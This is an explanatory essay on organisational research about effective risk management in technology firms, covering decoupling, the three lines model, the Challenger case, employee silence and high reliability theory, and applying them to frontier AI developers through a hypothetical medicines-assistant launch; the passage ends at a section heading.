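# What makes risk management effective inside technology firms: the organisational research and its application to frontier AI developers

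## What risk management in a technology firm consists of and how its success is judged

Risk management is the repeated work of identifying the harms a product could cause, judging how likely and how severe they are, reducing them, deciding whether to go ahead, and monitoring what happens afterwards. Risk governance is the set of rules for who in a company does this work, who decides, and who checks. In technology firms, the harms include leaked personal data, biased automated decisions, and software that criminals can misuse. Organisational researchers have spent decades trying to explain why some risk management changes what a firm builds and sells while some produces little more than documents.

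The difference matters most at frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their mistakes can affect people who have never used their products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, lists cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over the models among the risks. It also notes that harm may occur in a different country from the one where a developer built the system. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In early 2026 most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, so outsiders depended heavily on the companies' internal arrangements.

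### One launch, step by step

Suppose a company makes a phone app in which patients list their prescriptions, and wants to add an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists the standard steps for managing the risks as identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment, and monitoring and review. Any organisation can use the guideline, but ISO does not allow its use for certification, so a firm that says it follows the guideline cannot show a certificate as proof.

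**Identification.** The product manager, two engineers and a pharmacist list what could go wrong. The assistant might give a parent the adult dose for a child, show one patient's prescriptions to another, or tell someone in distress how much of a drug is lethal. To find these harms, the team can use published lists of AI harms, consult patients, or do threat modelling, which means tracing step by step how a harm could come about. Each harm then goes into a risk register, which gives every risk a priority, an owner and a plan. Harms left off the register have no owner, and what belongs on it is partly a political matter. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, the US standards institute, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

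**Assessment.** The engineers ask the assistant 400 questions about children's doses, and the pharmacist marks the answers. Twelve answers are dangerous, a rate of 3%, which exceeds the 0.1% limit the company set beforehand. A red team, whose members act as attackers, also tries to get lethal doses out of the assistant and fails. This failure is only partly reassuring, because Bengio and colleagues warn that such teams often miss flaws, especially when their time or access is limited.

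**Mitigation.** The engineers make the assistant refer questions about young children to a pharmacist, add a filter that checks every answer against a dosage table, and limit the first release to 5,000 patients. These safeguards overlap on purpose, so that one can catch what another misses. The team then tests again, because the company will be accepting whatever risk remains.

**The decision to ship.** In the second round, 3,000 questions produce two dangerous answers. That is below the limit, but with so few dangerous answers, the true rate could still be about twice the limit at the usual 95% level of confidence. The head of product wants to launch on Monday, ahead of a competitor. The head of risk wants two more weeks of testing. Assessment alone cannot settle this, and a firm can measure a risk well and still ship. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a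 frontier AI developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

**Monitoring.** After the launch, support staff log complaints, engineers read a sample of conversations, and the company withdraws the feature if patients report more than an agreed number of dangerous answers in a week. Staff add what they learn to the risk register and repeat the process for the next version.

### The three lines

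Many firms divide these jobs according to the three lines model. The standard description comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), which revised the older "three lines of defence" scheme and kept its numbering.

In the medicines launch, the product team is the first line. It is responsible for both the risk of a wrong dose and the sales target, and responsibility runs upward from the product manager to an executive such as the chief technology officer. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) proposes applying the three lines model, including internal audit, to AI companies. It advises against sharing the top responsibility between executives, because that dilutes it.

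The risk function is the second line. Its staff drafted the one-in-a-thousand limit, supplied the register and trained the engineers to use it. They also challenge the product team, as the head of risk is doing by asking for two more weeks. Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for compliance and in the second if they only advise. The second line remains part of management, and the IIA states that it is "never fully independent". A direct reporting line from the chief risk officer to the board helps, because without one the objection to Monday's launch may reach only the executive who wants to go ahead.

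Internal audit, the third line, has no vote on the launch. Its staff check whether the engineers ran the tests they recorded, whether anyone answered the risk function's objection, and whether other products met the same limit. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee. The board hires and fires the chief auditor and can meet them without executives present. This arrangement exists because outside directors work part-time and would otherwise depend on executives for information about the executives' own work. An auditor who had helped design the dose tests could not give independent assurance about them, so the board would need a qualified outsider instead.

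The numbers do not describe a sequence. All three roles run at once, and one team may hold parts of the first and second.

The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics have pointed out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and that with several layers of checkers, everyone may assume somebody else is in charge. *Risk and performance* (Bryce, Ashby and Ring, 2019) draws on 34 interviews in four organisations, all of which had struggled with a pure version of the model. According to the study, formal tools such as risk registers work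 only alongside informal ones such as trust and personal contacts, because staff who see a register as bureaucracy will fill it in badly.

### Three conditions an observer can check

Firms readily claim transparency, consistency and executive commitment, so these terms are useful only if someone can test whether a firm lacks them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is a good source of such tests. It guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company and how heavily to penalise it. Prosecutors ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice, and they look out for what the guide calls a "paper program". The guide deals with crime inside companies and lists factors that prosecutors have often found relevant. It does not prove that any of these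 factors prevents harm, but it turns vague qualities into specific things that a person can check.

Transparency is the extent to which information about risks reaches the people who need it. One sign of internal transparency is that the board reads about the two dangerous answers, and the head of risk's objection, before Monday. A sign that it is missing is an executive summary that lists the testing as "complete" and leaves out the result. The guide suggests checking internal reporting channels directly by following one employee's report from start to finish. External transparency, which concerns people outside the company, is present if the firm publishes the assistant's error rate and known weaknesses, and absent if patients and pharmacists can find only a page of principles. A firm can discuss risks frankly in its own meetings and still disclose nothing to the public.

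Consistency means applying the same rule in the same way across teams and over time, even when doing so hurts the business. For example, a consistent company would hold its most profitable product to the one-in-a-thousand limit even in the week a competitor launches, and would not raise the limit after seeing the test result. Prosecutors also look for consistency in discipline, asking whether similar misconduct was treated differently in different units or at different ranks. A limit that has never prevented anyone from doing what they wanted is almost no evidence of consistency.

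Executive commitment is what senior leaders do for risk management through money, staff, authority, pay and their own decisions, as distinct from what they say. It is a sign of commitment if the chief executive grants the two weeks and accepts the lost sales, and a sign of its absence if the chief executive refuses the risk function a second tester while doubling the product team. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to look for deals that the company stopped or modified because of compliance concerns, and for requests for resources that it denied. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive on its own. For example, a firm that has never halted a launch may have leaders who ignore warnings, or product teams that fix problems early enough to make a halt unnecessary.

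### Four levels of success

A firm can succeed at risk management in four senses, which differ in what they demand and in how hard they are to observe.

| Level | In the medicines launch | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A policy exists | A written rule sets the limit for dangerous answers | The document |
| 2. The practice is carried out | Engineers run the tests and the pharmacist marks them | Test records, staff accounts, observation |
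| 3. Decisions change | The launch waits, or the assistant ships without dose advice, because of the results | Launch plans from before and after the review |
| 4. Harm falls | Fewer patients take a wrong dose than would have done otherwise | Incident counts, with a comparison group or period |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A policy may not be followed in daily work, a gap that organisation theorists call decoupling. Engineers may run every test for a launch even though no result would have led anyone to change its date.

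The fourth level is the one the public cares about, but it is the hardest to establish because nobody can count the overdoses that did not happen. Bryce et al. describe this as a conundrum for risk managers, who ask busy colleagues for time now in return for a benefit that may take years to arrive and may never be visible. Incident counts can also mislead, because a firm that makes reporting easier will record more incidents even if its product has become safer. A single case proves little either way. An unsafe product can go a year without an incident by luck, and US prosecutors do not treat misconduct by itself as proof that a compliance programme was ineffective.

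Because of these obstacles, researchers often measure a proxy for reduced harm. Schuett cites a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark that linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, which is an outcome but not a reduction in harm. Schuett also cites a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. Perceived risk is a closer proxy, but a manager who has just been through an audit has reasons to feel safer even if the risk hasn't changed.

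Most research on technology firms stops at the first two levels. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest view of the methods used. It reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work, meaning company work to find and reduce harms from AI products. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Researchers used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26. In three they watched and questioned people at work, and in two they ran controlled experiments. These methods are good at recording which policies staff know of and which practices they say they follow. They can provide some evidence about the third level when a participant recalls a particular decision, and many of the studies include accounts of leaders resisting work that would cost money or delay a launch. But the researcher then has only one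 participant's memory of the dispute.

Evidence on harm is scarcer still. Bengio and colleagues describe knowledge of the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management as "limited", partly because of a lack of incident reporting. Without records of what went wrong, nobody can tell whether less is going wrong than before. The following sections therefore give the level each study reaches, because more completed risk registers do not necessarily mean fewer injured patients.

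## Why organisation theory expects risk management to fail or to hold

A company can have a written limit for dangerous answers, a risk team and an audit committee, and still ship an assistant that gives parents the adult dose for a child. Organisation theorists have several explanations for how this happens. Most came from studies of places such as schools, the space shuttle programme, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, so they are hypotheses when applied to technology firms. The explanations call for different remedies, because a firm whose staff ignore the rules has a different problem from one whose staff follow every rule while the limits slowly drift.

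### Policies that never reach the work

The idea of decoupling goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations keep adding offices, programmes and procedures even though researchers had repeatedly found that daily work departs from them. Their answer has five steps.

1. Laws, professions and public opinion come to treat certain structures, such as a safety department, as marks of a responsible organisation.
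2. Organisations adopt these structures whether or not they help with the work, because they bring legitimacy, funding and protection against charges of negligence. A "No Smoking" sign offers some of this protection even if nobody enforces it.
3. The structures then get in the way. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources contradict each other.
4. Managers could inspect closely and force the work to match the rules, but close inspection would mainly put the mismatches on record.
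5. Managers therefore keep the structure and the work apart. They delegate to professionals, leave goals vague, stop collecting data on results and turn inspections into formalities. Accreditors and trustees go along with this, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought that trusting people to work around ill-fitting rules might even be the best way to get good work from them. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that decoupling could be deliberate, but could also emerge unplanned when local units responded separately to outside pressure.

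Meyer and Rowan expected the widest gaps where outsiders cannot judge the output. An education, for example, is much harder for a buyer to inspect than a car. In the medicines launch, anyone with the test questions can count dangerous answers, so a gap should be noticed sooner than it would be with a promise to "respect patients' wellbeing".

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a different gap, which they call means–ends decoupling, has become more common and more consequential. Firms under pressure to be accountable increasingly do what their policies require, but nobody knows whether this achieves the purpose. For example, engineers may run every required dose test while patients go on taking wrong doses, because the tests do not resemble the questions patients ask. Bromley and Powell expect such firms to become more complicated, to reform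 themselves constantly and often to divert resources from their core goals.

Sociologists use the term recoupling for reconnecting a firm's policy to its daily practice. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) write in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* that recoupling typically requires either outside pressure, such as regulation, audits or public scrutiny, or commitment from higher management, and that firms should ideally turn either one into internal incentives. But neither guarantees recoupling. In *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) used survey and archival data to study corporate ethics programmes. Their results generally supported the view that outside pressure encourages programmes that firms can easily detach from daily work, and that top management's commitment can encourage both detached and integrated ones.

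The kind of pressure may explain the difference. A firm can satisfy a regulator who asks for a document by writing one, but a regulator who reruns the tests is harder to satisfy. Some policymakers may want only the document. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often promote rituals without expecting anyone to take them literally. Such policymakers are unlikely to apply the pressure that recoupling requires.

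Decoupling theory predicts that firms will sometimes adopt risk structures before seeing evidence that they work, and that policies adopted under outside pressure will change daily work less than those firms choose for their own reasons. The three lines model spread without good evidence that it works, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. But firms respond to pressure in different ways. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed share buyback programmes at large US corporations over six years, when outsiders were demanding more control over managers. Some companies carried out the programmes they had adopted, while others left them largely symbolic. Share purchases leave a financial trail, so the gap between policy and practice is much easier to measure there than in safety work.

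### Records that protect the firm

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a related objection in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). Because people look for someone to blame after a public failure, firms and professionals start managing what Power called secondary risks, the risks to their own reputation, alongside the original danger. They favour procedures they could defend to an inquiry, and they become reluctant to give frank opinions that might prove wrong. The head of risk at the medicines company might ask for a signed 40-item checklist and word every doubt with a future lawsuit in mind. The pharmacist would then spend the afternoon on the checklist instead of the assistant's answers.

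Similarly, Meyer and Rowan observed in 1977 that economic analyses nobody reads or believes can still be useful after a plan fails, because managers can cite them as proof that they decided prudently.

Defenders of formal risk management can reply that an auditor cannot check tests that nobody wrote down, and that fear of blame also leads managers to fix faults. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing seven people, supports them on the value of records. *System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, recounts that the presidential commission on the accident criticised NASA, the US space agency, for keeping no record of waivers and failing to analyse its flight history. On the eve of the launch, the engineers lacked data they needed to judge the danger. Power did not want firms to stop managing risk, and the disagreement is largely about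 whether anyone uses the records to make decisions. His objection would be much weaker if risk files regularly contained unwelcome judgements and managers changed product launches because of them. It would be stronger if firms that faced more legal liability wrote more in their risk files but changed fewer launches as a result.

### Exceptions that become the standard

Vaughan explains the Challenger accident as a result of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something they would once have treated as a warning. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, gas eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. The engineers recorded the damage as a possible danger, studied it, tried to fix it and formally accepted the remaining risk.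 The shuttle then flew again and came back safely.

The same cycle followed later cases of damage, with reviewers comparing new damage with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, one fix was to add heat-resistant putty, and each safe return seemed to show that the fixes worked. A second O-ring in the joint had kept the gas in, and NASA waived its own requirements so that flights could continue. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

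Vaughan identifies several reasons why warnings that look obvious now did not alarm the engineers. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed to be part of how the shuttle worked. NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure its annual funding from Congress, so it rarely had time to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly.

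The engineers were right to treat safe flights as evidence of safety, but 24 flights are not much evidence about a rare disaster. If every launch had carried a 12% chance of disaster, the shuttle programme would still have had about a one in twenty chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one. Psychologists have since tested in experiments how people interpret near misses of this kind.

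Vaughan's account suggests that openness is not enough. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, and before each flight the agency held a four-stage review that was adversarial and open to all. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information and analysis, so at each stage they approved the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle was safe to fly. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides up work and information can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

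An organisation that has halted launches can still drift. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. The chief executive of the medicines company might likewise stop a launch because the assistant had revealed a lethal dose, then a month later accept an error rate of 0.15% when the limit was 0.1%. If no patient complained, the next team might treat 0.15% as the limit, with every step formally signed off.

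After the Challenger accident, the commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at individual space centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Funding rose at first, but later budget cuts led NASA to reduce its safety staff again. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling foam as a maintenance problem. It then asked contractors to bid for a project to transform its culture within 36 months. It gave them three weeks over Christmas and New Year to bid, later extended by ten days. Vaughan points out that the accident investigators had criticised this same deadline pressure.

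Both cases come from NASA, and Vaughan studied them because they ended in disaster. Vaughan acknowledges that such a study easily misses the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented, and that researchers know less about organisations that reverse a decline. The theory predicts that limits will loosen after exceptions that end well, so it would be wrong about a firm that returned to its original limit after each exception or tightened it after a near miss.

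### Bad news that stays at the bottom

Senior managers at NASA knew about the damage and misjudged it, but in some other organisations senior managers never hear about the problem. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, wanted to explain why whole workforces, not just timid individuals, keep problems to themselves.

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers, who dislike criticism, especially from below. Many managers also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. They therefore make decisions without consulting staff, seldom ask for criticism and react badly when they get it. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In one example, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues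 may connect the two events even if they were unrelated, and the story spreads. Senior managers then hear no objections and may take the silence for consensus.

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, 34 of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Asked why, 30% mentioned being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 27.5% damaged relationships, 25% the futility of speaking up, and 22.5% punishment, such as losing a job or promotion. Of the 34, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also keeping quiet. The researchers recruited volunteers from part-time MBA classes and told them what the study was about, so the figures cannot show how common silence is in general, but the reasons are more informative. A rule against retaliation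 may protect someone's job, but it cannot stop colleagues from leaving a "troublemaker" out of meetings or make speaking up any less futile.

Morrison and Milliken recommend that leaders reward people who bring bad news, offer anonymous channels and act on what they hear. They also suggest appointing new top managers to break an entrenched silence, although they warn elsewhere that hiring them from outside can widen the gap between leaders and staff. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard management scholar, studies the opposite condition, psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can raise problems or admit mistakes without being punished.

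The theory would be wrong if employees reported as many problems to managers who punish or ignore them as to managers who respond. It does not account for the Challenger case, because hidden information does not explain why NASA kept flying. But silence and drift can occur together. After foam struck Columbia during its last launch, NASA's hierarchy stifled its engineers' concerns. By then the agency had been accepting foam damage for two decades.

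### Whether good organisation is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail even if a firm avoids all of these problems. The book followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and is the foundation of normal accident theory. The theory concerns systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. These systems are also tightly coupled, so a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. According to the theory, small faults in such a system will eventually combine into a serious accident.

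Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each safeguard is another part that can fail or confuse people. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, note that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island left the operators more confused. They also describe a dilemma in Perrow's theory. Central control keeps everyone's actions aligned, but operators need the freedom to respond quickly to surprises, and Perrow did not think an organisation could have both.

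Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators approached the question from the other side. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids to find out how people who run dangerous technology manage to avoid accidents. This became high reliability research. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised it in 1999 as five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes:

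- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff report every mistake, study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify interpretations.** They bring in people with different expertise, consider several explanations for an event and hold frequent adversarial reviews.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether known causes explain its behaviour.
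- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise dealing with surprises, including by improvising and by forming new teams quickly.
- **Under-specification of structures.** The person with the relevant expertise makes the decision, whatever their rank, and anyone can halt operations. Weick and Sutcliffe later called this habit deference to expertise.

The first habit directly counters the normalisation of deviance, because people treat a run of safe flights as a reason to look harder. The fifth goes further than the three lines model, in which the risk function advises and challenges. If the medicines company had this habit, the pharmacist could stop Monday's launch without asking the head of product.

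High reliability researchers answer Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and culture while leaving urgent decisions to the people on the spot. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may start out highly reliable, but its staff gradually depart from written procedure to save effort. Their shortcuts cause little trouble until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, which they can no longer do. On this view, high reliability research describes how organisations resist this drift, and normal accident theory describes what can happen when they fail.

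Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow's claim sets no deadline, so no accident-free period can refute it. The claim would lose support if complex, tightly coupled systems had no more serious accidents than simpler ones over the same amount of operation. High reliability researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so they could not see how many others had the same five habits and failed anyway. Their theory would be wrong if organisations with those habits had as many accidents as comparable ones without them.

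### What the theories predict

The theories have different implications for transparency, consistency and executive commitment.

| Theory | Transparency | Consistency | Executive commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Firms publish policies more readily than results | Staff keep to rules where outsiders can measure the outcome, and less elsewhere | It can bring practice into line, but leaders may also back a symbolic programme |
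| Power's critique | Documents multiply while frank opinions disappear | Teams fill in the same forms whatever the risk | Leaders pay for what they could defend after a failure |
| Normalisation of deviance | Sharing information fails if reviewers cannot test it independently | Each decision resembles the last while the limit moves | Leaders stop launches for clear dangers but not for ambiguous ones |
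| Silence | Bad news gets lost on its way up | One badly treated messenger can silence many others | Leaders' reactions to bad news matter more than their invitations to speak |
| Normal accidents | Operators may have the information and still not understand it in time | Fixed rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw | Leaders can reduce the danger by simplifying the system, but not by good management alone |
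| High reliability | Staff share mistakes and near misses widely | Goals stay fixed while authority moves to whoever knows most | Leaders put safety first and let junior staff stop work |

Investigators can use these differences to work out what went wrong in a particular firm. If the medicines company ships a dangerous assistant and its executives never saw the test results, silence is a plausible explanation. If they saw the results but compared them only with those of the previous version, drift is more likely. If the company never ran the tests that its policy requires, the problem is decoupling, and a better reporting channel would not fix it.

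## What interviews and fieldwork inside technology companies find

Most theories about why risk management fails come from other kinds of organisation, so it matters whether people inside technology companies describe the same problems. The broadest source is a review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026. They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "red teaming". They also searched databases in other fields, reading only the first 300 results of each query, and then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers from between 2018 and August 2025 that reported empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry.

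The search found 161 papers, two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Interviews were by far the most common method, and 18 of the workshop studies also included them. Very few researchers watched people at work or ran experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that met the criteria. They know the field well, but they were partly judging their own work, and Microsoft publishes one of the toolkits the papers discuss.

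### What has improved

Deng and colleagues see a change in the research from about 2023.

| Practice | Studies up to about 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Even staff with no formal role in it describe responsible AI as important to their company |
| Testing for bias | Developers found bias by chance, or looked for it after bad publicity | Some companies have their own test procedures, and some teams check for bias before they build a model |
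| Documentation | Often missing or patchy | Designated staff write it, and for some it counts towards their performance targets |
| Software toolkits | Many participants had never heard of them | Many participants already use them and adapt them |
| Involving users | Staff saw the value of it but seldom did it | Users help to find faults, though usually late in development |

Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the change could come from whom the researchers recruited. In one study in the review, Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought AI ethics had come to matter more.

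Companies have also created jobs for this work. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven occupations, including engineer, policy analyst and director. The study describes what employers ask for but does not show what the people they hire can change.

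All these gains are at the first two levels of success, where companies have more policies and staff carry out more of the practices, and even there they are uneven. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave the job to anyone with the expertise to do it, which is a classic case of decoupling. One of the reviewed studies also found engineers running every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picking some to argue that their model was fair. A company like that would count as having adopted the toolkit, but its tests would provide very little information about the model.

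### Why the work still comes second

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This count doesn't measure how many companies have the problem, and the reviewers' search terms included "challenges" and "needs", which favours papers about difficulties. Still, the complaint appears from the earliest studies to those of 2025, even though responsible AI roles and procedures multiplied over the same years. Companies seem to have found it easier to add these roles and procedures than to let the work compete with product launches for priority.

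Risk work is short of staff and time. Managers assign most engineers to building models, which leaves few for testing them, while jobs for designers and policy specialists are scarce and insecure. Product teams often set the deadlines and budgets, so there may be time for only a superficial check. Staff compensate by working beyond their formal roles, and many studies link this to burnout. Some of their colleagues avoid the work and choose projects with more resources. The shortages are worse at start-ups than at large companies, because even founders and engineers who see the value of a bias check may be struggling to keep the business alive.

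Participants in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Michael Power attributed such paperwork to fear of blame, but these employees mostly pointed to lack of time. If time is the problem, more staff might turn the reviews back into proper assessments, but they would do little if employees are writing the reviews mainly for a future inquiry.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined the obstacles more closely in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants through referrals from earlier ones. To focus on people whose work affected products, they excluded anyone who only did research. Fourteen participants worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their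 performance reviews, because companies mostly judged staff on revenue or on measures such as clicks and new users.

Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go live. Some volunteers risked their promotion to do this work, which could seem to them like unpaid overtime.

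A few organisations had arrangements that helped. They reviewed AI systems before problems arose, gave staff a way to take concerns to management, held teams to their promises, and rewarded people for teaching colleagues about risks. Rakova and colleagues also asked participants to describe an ideal future. Most wanted a mandatory review before every new feature, and some wanted product teams' targets to cover responsible AI. At a conference workshop, 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company, and several recommended a final veto over AI systems. These proposals may be good, but the researchers did not test them. Their evidence on obstacles is stronger because it comes from experience.

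Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, trace the low priority to the way technology companies are run. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Twenty-one worked mainly on AI ethics, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They identified three obstacles:

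- **Launch dates.** Product managers control the time and money, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after training their model, when major criticism was hardest to act on.
- **Metrics.** An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find proof that slowing things down would cost less than the harm it prevented. The intern never saw evidence that strong.
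- **Reorganisations.** The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each reshuffle could break up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and take with it the knowledge of what earlier teams had tried.

The second obstacle puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to slow down. In the medicines launch, the head of risk would have to prove that the assistant will hurt patients, while the head of product would not have to prove that it is safe. Relying on numbers can also narrow the discussion. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that quantified practices such as model cards (standard summaries of a model's performance) can make lived experience seem a less legitimate kind of evidence.

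Ali and colleagues report two smaller findings about transparency inside companies. A director at a large technology company said that ethical problems "rarely surface" there because it was well managed, and bristled at the idea of consulting its fairness team, although academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This sample is too small to show much about the industry, but product managers cannot ask for advice from a team they don't know exists.

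### What happens to people who object

Most of the ethics staff had no authority over products, so they had to persuade people one at a time. Ali and colleagues call them ethics entrepreneurs. They looked for allies, worked out who had influence in each team, and took care not to message engineers too often. They tended to work closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. This can make scrutiny uneven, because a team that ignores concerns may get less of it than one that listens.

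It also leaves one person to bear the risk of objecting. A participant whom the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left after realising that if a problem appeared near a launch, he would have to blow the whistle without protection. Others said that speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. A small minority described a safer arrangement that did not depend on an individual to object. Every product had to go through an impact assessment at the start, and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones.

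Engineers without an ethics role face similar choices. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers in an open question whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on. They advertised the survey on Twitter, message boards and the blog of a popular programming site, and at a developer meetup. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The respondents had been writing code for an average of 17 years.

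What happened after someone raised a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes. The company investigated at once because there had recently been several well-known crane accidents, and it traced the fault to a data entry error. The same engineer also worked on a system for deciding who could buy flood insurance. The client wanted to round down the coordinates of each property, which would have wrongly denied cover to some people. The engineer suggested adding a third answer, "check further", for homes near the boundary. The client refused to discuss it, the engineer's manager threatened dismissal, and the engineer quit. Another participant, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business itself but saw no point in saying so, since the only remedy was to close the company.

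Others did deliberately poor work, moved to another project or refused outright. One person refused to roll out a rushed update to hospital software and dared the manager to fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. When people resigned, some companies hired a replacement, but one client cancelled a project after a contractor left. These are accounts of changed decisions, the third level of success, but each comes from the person who claims to have changed the decision.

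Savings, dependants and visas affected who could risk objecting. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold visas tied to their jobs, so if they lose their job they have only a short time to find another or leave the country. Trust in managers also helped some people speak up, but others found it harder to challenge a friendly boss, and one person found it easier when working remotely because there was less of a relationship to damage. Being on good terms with the boss is therefore not the same as psychological safety, which depends on what happens after someone raises a problem.

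Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns, so they could not say how common such concerns are. A 2024 survey gives a rough idea. More than half of 421 developers had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). However, regret is a broad measure, and developers may feel it long after an objection could have helped.

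### The arguments staff use to win support

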